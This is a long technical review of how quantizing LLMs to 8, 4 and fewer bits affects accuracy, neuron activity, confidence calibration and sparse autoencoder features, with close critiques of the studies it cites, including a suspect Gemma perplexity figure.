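| 27 billion weights, 4-bit | about 14 GB | 96.3% | 1.21% |
| 9 billion weights, 16-bit | 18 GB | 91.6% | 0.61% |
| 9 billion weights, 4-bit | about 5 GB | 95.2% | 0.43% |

The large 4-bit model solved 4.7 points more tasks than the small 16-bit one and needed less memory. It also called unavailable tools twice as often, which could matter in a system that doesn't tolerate failed calls. The difference in tasks solved is somewhat uncertain, because the small model's score rose by 3.6 points when it was quantized from 16 bits to 4. Much of that rise is probably noise, since quantization is unlikely to have improved the model.

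The small model at 4 bits may be the best value of the four, since it uses about a third of the large one's memory. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* reports a similar pattern, with all three sizes of Gemma 4 passing between 80 and 84 of the 87 checks they shared. With reasoning off, a file three times as large passed four more checks, but that difference is too small to be conclusive with only 87 checks. The larger model may well do better on harder tasks, so it is worth repeating the comparison on the user's own tasks.

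As the bit width falls, there is less reason to choose a larger model over a smaller one at higher precision. Unsloth's 1-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B scored close to chance on difficult science questions, and Unsloth lists its memory requirement as 7 to 8 GB. The same memory could hold a model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits, a precision at which most models lose very little performance.

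## Neuron activity, attribution and calibration at 8 and 4 bits

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined whether neurons in six quantized models still behave as they do at full precision. The models were Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights), Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen 2.5 at 3 and 7 billion weights, and Meta's older OPT-6.7B. All six date from 2022 to 2024 and are small by current standards. Singh and Sajjad ran them at 16, 8 and 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library, which provides LLM.int8() for 8-bit models and NF4 for 4-bit ones.

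The models gave single-token answers to questions from five datasets. BoolQ has true-or-false questions, PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks, HellaSwag asks how a text continues, Jigsaw contains toxic comments, and IMDB contains film reviews to label as positive or negative. To save computing time, Singh and Sajjad recorded neurons in only the first, middle and last layers. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the neuron counts would not show any damage confined to the other 29.

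### Dead neurons

A dead neuron stays at or near zero for every input. Quantization could create more of them, as in the earlier example where rounding turned a neuron's small weights into zeros. Neurons in OPT-6.7B output exactly zero for any negative input, so Singh and Sajjad counted one as dead if its activation was zero on every example. The other models use smoother functions that rarely give an exact zero. For these, the activation $a_{j,d}$ of neuron $j$ had to satisfy

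$$-0.1 \le a_{j,d} \le 0.1 \quad \text{for every example } d$$

The table gives the percentage of dead neurons in the layers that had any worth comparing.

| Model and layer | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, first | 23.35 | 23.45 | 23.43 |
| OPT-6.7B, middle | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-2, first | 21.51 | 21.52 | 21.46 |
| Llama-2-7B, first | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B, first | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

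Each of these layers in OPT-6.7B has 16,384 neurons, so the first layer gained only about 13 dead neurons at 4 bits. The middle layer gained about 18, a rise of almost half from a very low base. Neither Qwen model had dead neurons at any precision.

The results for Llama, Qwen and Mistral are less informative than they seem. These models use the SiLU activation function, which dips to about −0.28 for moderately negative inputs. A neuron whose input always stays near −1.3 hardly responds to anything, but the test does not flag it because its output is about −0.28. The test also does not flag a neuron that has a single larger activation among thousands of examples, so it would miss one that quantization had silenced on nearly all inputs.

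### Salient neurons and integrated gradients

An active neuron may have no influence on the answer. Singh and Sajjad estimated influence with integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. It corrects a weakness of ordinary gradients, which measure only the effect of a small change. Suppose a score equals a neuron's activation up to 1, and then stays at 1. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, although the neuron has raised the score from 0 to 1.

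Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, often zero, to the actual activations $x$. For a score $F$, the attribution of neuron $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the neuron's full contribution.

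Singh and Sajjad called a neuron salient if its attribution was more than 0.8 of the largest in its layer:

$$\frac{n_j}{\max_k n_k} > 0.8$$

They applied this test to a neuron's attribution at the most influential input token, to its total over all tokens, and to its highest value at any token. They listed a neuron once if it passed any of these tests on any question. Because attribution takes a lot of computation, they used only BoolQ.

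| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Change from 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 | +14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 | +9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 | +5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 | −8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 | −25% |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding noise makes small models use more neurons for their predictions, while larger models lose some representations that were spread over many neurons. Llama-2-7B doesn't fit this pattern, and they point out that its feed-forward layers are as wide as those of the smaller Qwen model. The evidence that model size matters is weak because the study used only five models and one dataset, with no repeated runs.

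The counts in individual layers also change irregularly. Nearly all of Mistral's decline came from the first layer, where the count fell from 513 to 142, while the middle layer's count rose from 936 to 951. In the first layer of the larger Qwen model, the count fell from 816 to 439 at 8 bits but only to 700 at 4 bits. If rounding error alone caused the change, the coarser 4-bit grid should have had the larger effect.

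Some of these changes may come from the threshold. Suppose four neurons have attributions of 10, 9, 8.5 and 3, and the first three are salient. If quantization raises the largest to 12 and leaves the others unchanged, the second and third fall to 0.75 and 0.71 of the maximum, so only the first is still salient. The total also combines many questions, so a higher count could mean that each answer depends on more neurons, or only that different questions depend on different neurons.

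### Redundant neurons

Two neurons are redundant if they carry almost the same information. Singh and Sajjad computed the Pearson correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons in a layer and called a pair redundant if the absolute correlation exceeded 0.8. This measure compares neurons within one model, unlike the correlation described earlier between the same neuron in two models. Singh and Sajjad expected quantization to increase redundancy, since different high-precision values can round to the same low-precision one.

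| Model | Redundant pairs at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

Redundancy rose slightly in Llama-2-7B but fell in Phi-2, by 14 percent at 4 bits. The measurements cover only these two models, again on BoolQ. A large rise would have been surprising, because each neuron in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 input weights, and two neurons become identical only if each pair of corresponding weights rounds to the same value.

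Pair counts also exaggerate small changes, because $n$ neurons that all correlate with one another form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A single group of about 1,348 neurons would account for every redundant pair in the 16-bit Phi-2, and removing 97 of them would account for the entire drop at 4 bits. The pairs probably belong to several groups, but the number of neurons that changed could be similarly small.

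### Equal counts of different neurons

The main limit of these results is that they give the number of dead neurons but not which neurons are dead. Suppose that, in a layer of ten neurons, numbers 2, 5 and 9 are dead in the original and numbers 2, 6 and 7 are dead in the quantized copy. Both models have three dead neurons, but 5 and 9 have begun to respond and 6 and 7 have stopped. Five neurons are on at least one list and only neuron 2 is on both, so the Jaccard index is 1/5, or 0.2.

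Copies of a model at different precisions can have similar accuracy but give different answers. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) found that simulated 8-bit and 6-bit copies of Qwen3-0.6B scored within 0.3 points of each other on 8,398 multiple-choice questions but answered 15.8 percent of them differently.

The sizes of two sets of salient neurons give only an upper limit on their overlap. Phi-2's sets contain 966 and 1,104 neurons, so their Jaccard index can be at most 966/1,104 = 0.88 and could be zero. For Mistral, the upper limit is 0.75.

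The dead neurons in OPT-6.7B are probably mostly the same ones before and after quantization, since an input far below zero will usually stay below zero after slight rounding. We can be less sure of this for salient neurons, because a small change can move a neuron across the 0.8 threshold. Singh's master's thesis, *Interpreting the Effect of Quantization on LLMs* (2024), reported that the learning pattern of salient neurons in Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B stayed consistent under quantization. That is encouraging, but the later paper gives only counts for these neurons, which don't show whether the same neurons stay salient.

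One simple test is to compare which parts of a model matter most before and after quantization. *Silent Alarm* (2026) does this for the layers that best separate dangerous from harmless requests, using 4-bit quantization. The overlap between the two sets of layers, measured by the Jaccard index, was above 0.9 in four of six models and zero in one, which had only two important layers before quantization. A low overlap doesn't prove that the computation broke, since the layers that dropped out may have mattered little. Studies of sparse autoencoder features and of neurons that support particular facts make similar comparisons at a finer scale.

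### Large accuracy losses in some models

Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change that would discourage using quantization as a reliable method. In most of their tests, accuracy fell by only 1 to 4 points. But Llama-2-7B lost 14 points on toxic comments at 4 bits, and Phi-2 lost 17 points on film reviews at 8 bits. The smaller Qwen model lost 7 points on HellaSwag at 4 bits, and Phi-2 lost 5 on PIQA at 8 bits.

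These exceptions matter more to a user than the average does. For example, Llama-2-7B would be much worse at filtering comments after compression to 4 bits. The dead-neuron counts hardly changed in either Llama-2-7B or Phi-2, so they did not predict these losses. The salient and redundant neuron counts cannot explain the losses, because those counts came from BoolQ and the losses occurred on other datasets.

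Phi-2's accuracy loss on film reviews is odd because it occurred at 8 bits, while Singh and Sajjad report no comparable loss at 4 bits. The answer format may be the cause. If the quantized model more often began its answer with a word such as "The", a test that checks only one token would count the answer as wrong even if the model could still classify the review. Reading the raw answers would settle this faster than counting neurons.

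### Confidence and calibration

Singh and Sajjad also measured confidence calibration. They used adaptive calibration error, which sorts the predictions for each possible answer by probability and divides them into groups of equal size:

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\mathrm{acc}(r,k)-\mathrm{conf}(r,k)\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible answers and $R$ is the number of groups. For each answer and group, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of cases in which that answer was correct and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average probability the model gave it. If a model gives "true" an average probability of 0.9 in one group of questions but "true" is correct for 80 percent of them, the gap between $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ for that group is 0.1. The older expected calibration error (ECE) divides the probability scale into ranges of equal width, so some ranges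 may hold almost no predictions.

After quantization, calibration error stayed the same or rose in both Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral. In Llama-2-7B, it fell at 8 bits, but results were mixed at 4 bits. Singh and Sajjad judge the changes too small to undermine the models' reliability.

However, calibration can stay stable even when a model gets much worse. On toxic comments, 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14 points of accuracy and 13 points of average confidence, so the gap between them hardly changed. The drop in confidence is useful if somebody is monitoring it.

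Earlier work found more harm. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) tested 4-bit GPTQ on models such as BLOOM, OPT, Mistral-7B and the first LLaMA-7B. Their main finding was that calibration error generally rose, although Singh and Sajjad cite the paper as showing that quantization improves calibration.

Proskurina and colleagues also show why average confidence can be a poor measure. On HellaSwag, Mistral's average confidence in its own answers stayed at about 96.9 percent after quantization, while the average probability it gave to the correct answer fell from 61.1 to 59.7 percent. In LLaMA-7B, the probability of the correct answer fell from 56.8 to 53.7 percent. For BLOOM and OPT, confidence changed most on the HellaSwag questions where it had been low before quantization.

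Newer studies mostly find somewhat worse calibration at 4 bits. *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared bitsandbytes and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the original models. Calibration error rose in 41 of 48 measurements. It rose by up to 48 percent in Llama and 36 percent in Qwen, but never changed by more than 3 percent in Mistral.

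Both error measures that Zhong and colleagues use also depend on things other than calibration. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always reports 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.21. The other measure, their own upper bound on calibration error, is 0.42 for the same model. Part of the increase could therefore come from lower accuracy or less decisive answers.

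Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison with Singh and Sajjad because they included the same NF4 format. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, they tested eight models on nine datasets. NF4 raised ECE in 48 of the 72 combinations (66.7 percent). Singh and Sajjad's mixed results are therefore unsurprising, although NF4 worsened calibration in most cases here.

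Yang and colleagues found larger changes on individual questions. NF4 shifted mean confidence by only 0.019, but the margin between the two most likely answers changed by 0.138, probably because rises and falls in confidence partly cancel in an average. If a model's probabilities for two options move from 51 and 49 percent to 95 and 5 percent, its answer stays the same, but a program that sends doubtful cases to a person would send only the first result.

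The calibration data that GPTQ uses can matter as much as the format. Yang and colleagues tested models on judging whether a passage contained the answer to a question. When they calibrated GPTQ on ordinary encyclopedia text, the 4-bit models agreed with their originals on 74.5 percent of these judgments. Agreement rose to 85.0 percent when they kept the method and bit width the same but used a mixture weighted toward questions on which the original had been unsure.

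### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence showing which answers are wrong. If it is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence on every question, its calibration error is zero, but a user can't tell which answers to check. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

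Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, found that quantization can make a model's token probabilities worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones while barely changing accuracy. The study tested Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text, on 100 food photographs, both clean and degraded by blur, glare or poor light. Quantizing the 2-billion-weight version to NF4 lowered accuracy from 90.4 to 88.8 percent, but the AUROC of its token probabilities, which measures this separation, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Expected calibration error was at most 0.07 for every version, so it would not have revealed the problem.

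The 4-bit model also gave a confidence number in only 64 percent of answers when asked for one, compared with 99 percent at 16 bits. It often gave only the name of the dish, and Ferdous marked these answers correct if the name was right. A stricter scoring program would have recorded a large loss of accuracy.

Ferdous set a confidence threshold on clean photographs so that the small 4-bit model would answer 90 percent of them and decline the rest. With the same threshold under strong glare, the model gave wrong answers on 12 percent of all images. The 4-bit version with 7 billion weights let no wrong answers through. Its AUROC was 0.98, better than that of the small model at 16 bits, so a larger quantized model may be the better choice for a system that must defer when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence covers only one model family and one kind of photograph.

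Text models show smaller losses of the same kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 4-bit AWQ lowered Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.981 to 0.935 on a clinical task and raised its ECE from 0.15 to 0.26. Mistral had looked robust in Zhong and colleagues' tests, so a good result on general questions may not carry over to a specialised use.

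The choice of measure can also create an apparent effect of quantization. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in a format with about 5 bits per weight. The order of four subject areas by AUROC was the same at both precisions, with arts highest and science lowest. But arts moved from last to first by M-ratio, which divides an estimate of how well confidence tracks correctness by an estimate of task performance. The reordering is weak evidence of a change inside the model, because the divisor was small, which makes the ratio unstable, and the model chose its answers with some randomness.

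### Recalibrating the quantized model

Calibration error is one of the easier kinds of quantization damage to repair, and the repair doesn't require the full-precision model. Khan and T used half of their questions to fit a simple correction that converts the spread of the 8-bit model's probabilities into a new confidence value, then tested it on the other half. For Qwen3-0.6B, ECE fell from 0.181 to 0.032.

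This correction doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so AUROC stayed at 0.68. Khan and T also ran a 6-bit copy and treated disagreement between the two models as a warning sign, but this raised AUROC by only 0.001. Asking the 8-bit model again with the answer options in a different order raised it to 0.73.

A system that declines uncertain questions needs a threshold chosen on the quantized model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) chose thresholds this way for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using a set of science questions. The error rate stayed below the 10 percent target at every precision, even though accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 points at 4 bits, but the 4-bit Gemma model declined more questions.

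## Sparse autoencoder features at 8 to 4 bits

Quantization leaves the number of dead neurons nearly unchanged, but that count can't show whether the model still represents the same concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help check this by splitting a model's activations into thousands of separate features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tracked individual features as the bit width fell from 8 to 4. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024, only about half of the features still closely matched their original behaviour at 6 bits, although perplexity had risen by just 4 percent.

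Whether quantization changes sparse autoencoder features matters to anyone who studies a full-precision model and then deploys a quantized copy. For example, a safety team might find a feature that fires on requests for weapons and build a monitor on it. If rounding changes when the feature fires, the monitor could fail without any noticeable change in benchmark scores.

### One fixed SAE for both models

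Duan ran the same text through the original model and the rounded one. At every token, an SAE converted the residual stream at one layer into feature activations. Other researchers had trained the SAEs on the full-precision models, and Duan used them unchanged in both runs, so any difference in activations had to come from the model's weights. As a check, Duan compared the original model with itself and got a correlation of 1 for every feature.

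For each feature $j$, let $a_t$ be its activation at token $t$ in the original model minus its average over all tokens, and let $b_t$ be the same quantity in the rounded model. The score is the Pearson correlation:

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 \, \sum_t b_t^2}}$$

A feature "survived" if its score was above 0.9 and was "damaged" if the score was below 0.5. Duan called everything in between "degraded".

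Suppose a feature has these activations over six tokens:

| Token | Original model | Rounded model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Both columns have a mean of 2. The products of the deviations from the mean add up to 18, and the squared deviations add up to 30 for the original model and 26 for the rounded one. The score is 18/√(30 × 26) = 0.64, so the feature is degraded. After rounding, it still fires most strongly on the third token, but it now responds to the second and no longer responds to the sixth.

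The real scores are based on 500,000 tokens for Gemma-2-2B and 200,000 for Pythia-70M, a small research model. They cover only features that fire on more than one in a thousand tokens in the original model, which are 7,144 of the 16,384 features in the Gemma SAE and 5,688 of the 32,768 in the Pythia SAE. A feature for a rare and dangerous topic could easily be excluded, particularly since the text came from Wikipedia.

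### Feature survival at each bit width

| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity change | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% |
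| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% |

At 8 bits, nearly all features survive in both models. At 6 bits, rounding degrades almost half of Gemma's features but damages none. At 4 bits, it damages more than half.

The changes are large considering how little the weights moved. Gemma's 6-bit weights had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals. One reason is that each layer adds its own rounding error to the residual stream. The SAE may also amplify small errors. In Gemma Scope, the public collection that supplied the Gemma SAE, each feature has a learned threshold and outputs zero until its input exceeds it. If the threshold is 3, a fall in the input from 3.1 to 2.9 changes the activation from 3.1 to 0.

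Survival also depends heavily on the layer. When Duan repeated the Pythia test two layers earlier, 99.95 percent of features survived at 6 bits, compared with 62.4 percent in the main test. At 5 bits, the figures were 94.7 and 38.0 percent. Survival falls with precision at both layers, and Duan treats the second layer as confirmation of the first. But the same rounded model can look almost intact or badly changed depending on which layer the SAE reads, so a single survival figure doesn't describe the whole model.

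### The cutoff and the quantizer

The share of surviving features also depends on where one draws the line. For Pythia at 6 bits, Duan tried four cutoffs:

| Correlation needed to survive | Features that survive |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80.1% |
| 0.85 | 73.1% |
| 0.90 | 62.4% |
| 0.95 | 44.4% |

Gemma's survival share of 51.3 percent is probably just as sensitive to the cutoff. Its median correlation at 6 bits was 0.903, so the cutoff of 0.9 is near the middle of the distribution. At 8 bits the median was 0.971, and a cutoff of 0.98 would have failed more than half of the features at a precision that most people consider safe. The median correlation, which fell from 0.971 to 0.950 and then 0.903, is a better summary than the survival share and makes the loss look much smaller.

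Correlation ignores uniform changes in activation strength, so a feature can have a perfect correlation and still fail in use. If rounding halved all its activations, a monitor that raises an alarm above an activation of 5 would miss a case that used to reach 8 and now reaches 4. Conversely, a feature with a correlation of 0.85 counts as degraded but may still separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones well, if most of the change is in how strongly it fires on the dangerous ones.

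The quantizer simulated round-to-nearest, with one scale per output row of weights. In most of Gemma-2-2B's matrices, a row has 2,304 weights, so one outlier widens the rounding step for all of them, whereas NF4 usually has a separate scale for each block of 64. GPTQ and AWQ also lose less accuracy than simple rounding, and few people would deploy a 4-bit model that raised perplexity by 46 percent. The 12.4 percent feature survival at 4 bits is therefore a poor guide to the 4-bit models people download. The 8-bit result is more useful, since simple rounding works reasonably well at that precision.

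### Predicting which features survive

Duan used a logistic regression to predict which features would survive 6-bit quantization. Its only inputs were four measurements of each feature in the original model: how rarely it fires, its average activation, its highest activation, and the ratio of highest to average. The AUROC was 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma.

A feature's peak activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived quantization. In the quarter of Gemma features with the lowest peaks, 5 percent survived, compared with 92 percent in the quarter with the highest. For Pythia, the range was 13 to 96 percent.

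Part of this follows from the arithmetic of correlation. If the feature in the six-token example were five times as strong, its original activations would be 0, 0, 30, 0, 15 and 15. With the same rounding errors, its score would rise from 0.64 to 0.99. Strong features survive because an error of a given size is small next to them, which is also how Duan explains the result. This makes the prediction less surprising but still useful, because somebody choosing features for a monitor could favor those with high peaks before the model is compressed. However, the predictor hasn't been fitted to GPTQ or AWQ builds, and statistics from the original model can't replace a direct comparison where one is possible.

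Pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some weights to zero, changes many of the same features as rounding. Duan pruned the smallest 16 to 18 percent of weights, enough to bring perplexity close to that of the 6-bit models. The sets of features that did not survive pruning and rounding had a Jaccard index of 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma.

The overlap in Gemma is stronger than the index suggests, because nearly every feature that rounding degraded also degraded under pruning. Pruning affected more features (61.4 percent, compared with 48.7 percent for rounding), so the index could not have exceeded 48.7/61.4 = 0.79. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would have scored about 0.37. The features that change seem to be weak in the original model and vulnerable to almost any disturbance, so studies of pruning can help explain what happens under quantization.

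### Perplexity and feature changes

The study reports that Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6 percent at 7 bits while 18.7 percent of its features degraded. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have thought the compressed model was better than the original. The improvement ranged from 6.3 to 6.7 percent across five random samples of the text, so it was not an accident of sampling.

However, Duan's perplexity for the original model looks wrong. It was 458 when the text came in separate blocks of 256 tokens and 46 when the model could see more of the preceding text. On the same WikiText-2 articles, Taylor and McCoy measured 10.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 7.4 for Gemma 3 4B in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) gives 8.5 to 8.9 for a compressed Gemma model with 2 billion weights, possibly from the first generation.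 A normal figure for Gemma-2-2B is therefore probably around 8 to 11.

Missing context explains only part of the gap. In the second test, nearly every token had at least 1,536 tokens before it, and perplexity was still several times too high. Duan does warn that the figure of 46 is not comparable with published benchmarks.

The problem also appears in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), which reports a perplexity of 410 for the unpruned Gemma-2-2B and suggests short context as the cause. But Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 17.7 in the same paper, compared with 10.2 in Taylor and McCoy's tests. If short context less than doubled Llama's perplexity, it is unlikely to have multiplied Gemma's by 40 or more.

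A more likely cause is a missing start token, a marker that Gemma models expect at the beginning of a text. In the Hugging Face discussion *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, the people who run a public leaderboard traced unexpectedly low Gemma 2 results to this omission. smart-liu reported the same problem with the older Gemma-7B in *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*. The missing token might also explain Duan's numbers, but this is a guess.

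Whatever the cause, the model was predicting text far worse than it should. A small disturbance can improve a malfunctioning model by partly cancelling the fault, so the gain at 7 bits is weak evidence about a Gemma model that works normally. The fault could also affect the survival figures, because the features came from the same runs that produced the perplexity of 458.

Even if the Gemma example turns out to be an artefact, the Pythia results support the more modest claim that a small rise in perplexity is poor evidence that every feature still behaves as it did. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by 2.3 percent while 13.7 percent of features degraded. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct next token, which many internal changes can leave nearly the same.

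### Reusing an SAE or training a new one

Using the same SAE on the original and quantized models lets researchers compare features directly, because feature 512 in one is still feature 512 in the other. But an SAE trained on the original model may not suit the quantized one, and it can't reveal features that only the quantized model has. Researchers can instead train a new SAE on the quantized model, but this takes more compute, and they must then work out which new feature corresponds to which old one.

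Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the original models with SAEs trained on pruned ones. They pruned half the weights in most matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B using Wanda, a method that keeps weights that are large and receive strong inputs. In Gemma's residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7 percent of the variance, almost as much as the 88.3 percent for the SAE trained on the pruned model. The gap was wider for the feed-forward output, where the original SAE explained 63.1 percent and the newly trained one 75.0 percent.

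The original SAE sometimes did better on other tests, such as RAVEL, which checks whether researchers can change one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others. On the feed-forward output, the original SAE scored higher for all six pairs of entities and attributes. On the residual stream, it scored higher for the three pairs about Nobel laureates but lower for the three about cities. These results support reusing the original SAE, though some of the difference may be due to how well each SAE was trained. Gupte and colleagues left quantized models to future work.

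Their pruned Gemma had a perplexity of about 23 on other text. Duan measured twice that for the intact model, even with long context, which is another sign that something was wrong with Duan's perplexity tests.

A LessWrong post, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, reports a similar test on Gemma 3 models that were actually quantized with the bitsandbytes library. The test measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of activation variance that the SAE fails to reproduce.

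| Model | FVU at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |

The SAE's reconstruction error hardly changed, even though quantization moved the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times that error. This does not necessarily contradict Duan, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose one feature stands for the direction (1, 0) and another for (0, 1). If rounding moves an activation from (3, 0) to (2, 2), the SAE can reconstruct both points with zero error, but it uses only the first feature for the original point and both features for the new one. The post did not compare individual features, and its author acknowledges that this is the necessary next step.

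Good SAE reconstruction doesn't show that the model still works. Borobia and colleagues applied an official SAE to Gemma 3 1B after half of the model's weights had been pruned with Wanda. The unexplained variance rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, and they concluded that the SAE was still usable. But the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, which means it had lost nearly all ability to predict text.

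### Features that change between training runs

Training a new SAE also introduces a difference unrelated to compression. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers, a result cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026).

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between.

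Borobia and colleagues found far less agreement, with only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matching between two of their SAEs with different seeds. Their rule was somewhat stricter, since two features had to be each other's closest match, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that a one-to-one rule made little difference in their own data.

The amount of training data better explains the low match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 percent of features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, rising to 29 percent at 50 million. Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million tokens, less than the smallest amount tested, so a match of a few percent is roughly what one would expect.

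The SAEs trained on little data still reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. A researcher could therefore train a new SAE on a quantized model, see low reconstruction error, and wrongly attribute its different features to quantization. To separate the effects of quantization from those of SAE training, the researcher would also need to train a second SAE on the original model and compare it with the first SAE trained on that model.

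Borobia and colleagues do compare against this baseline. When they pruned 30 percent of Gemma-2-2B's weights with Wanda, 79.4 percent of features matched, compared with 21.3 percent when they removed the smallest weights regardless of input. They take these results as evidence that the matches reflect the model, because both figures are far above the few percent that match between seeds.

These comparisons used seed 0 as the reference. If the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same random values, some features may match because neither copy moved far from its starting point. This could also produce the most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning much better than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30 percent of weights removed, 76.0 percent of the rarest fifth survived, but only 14.6 percent of the most frequent fifth did. In this type of SAE, training updates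 a feature mainly on tokens where it fires, so a rare feature would stay closer to its starting point. Comparing SAEs with different seeds would show how much of the pattern remains.

Duan's fixed SAE avoids this problem, and rare features also survived somewhat better there once the predictor accounted for activation strength. The pattern may therefore be real, although the shared seed could have exaggerated it.

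Using a fixed SAE doesn't fully remove the instability, because another SAE trained on the same layer would have partly different features, and a different share of them might survive quantization. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappear individually still occupy, as a group, much the same region of activation space in every run. Rounding might similarly shift activity from one feature to a close neighbour, which would lower both correlations without losing the information. Comparing groups of related features would test this.

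### Surviving features and causal importance

A degraded feature matters most if the model uses it. Duan did not test whether the model uses the degraded features, and proposes steering and auditing experiments as the next step. The study does not show that a degraded feature changed anything the model wrote, and some steering directions still work at 4 bits.

Borobia and colleagues tested whether the features that survive pruning are the most important ones. They took the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned models and the 100 that matched worst. They switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using KL divergence. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the average was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The two groups differed by at most 1.2 percent in every model, so the researchers concluded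 that survival doesn't predict importance.

The conclusion may be right, but the experiment could hardly have contradicted it. The experiment switched off a feature by replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. This also removes everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was 36 to 41 percent of the variance in the three original models. If that loss alone moves the output by 0.690, a feature that adds 0.001 and another that adds 0.005 would score roughly 0.691 and 0.695, which look nearly equal even though the second feature has five times the effect.

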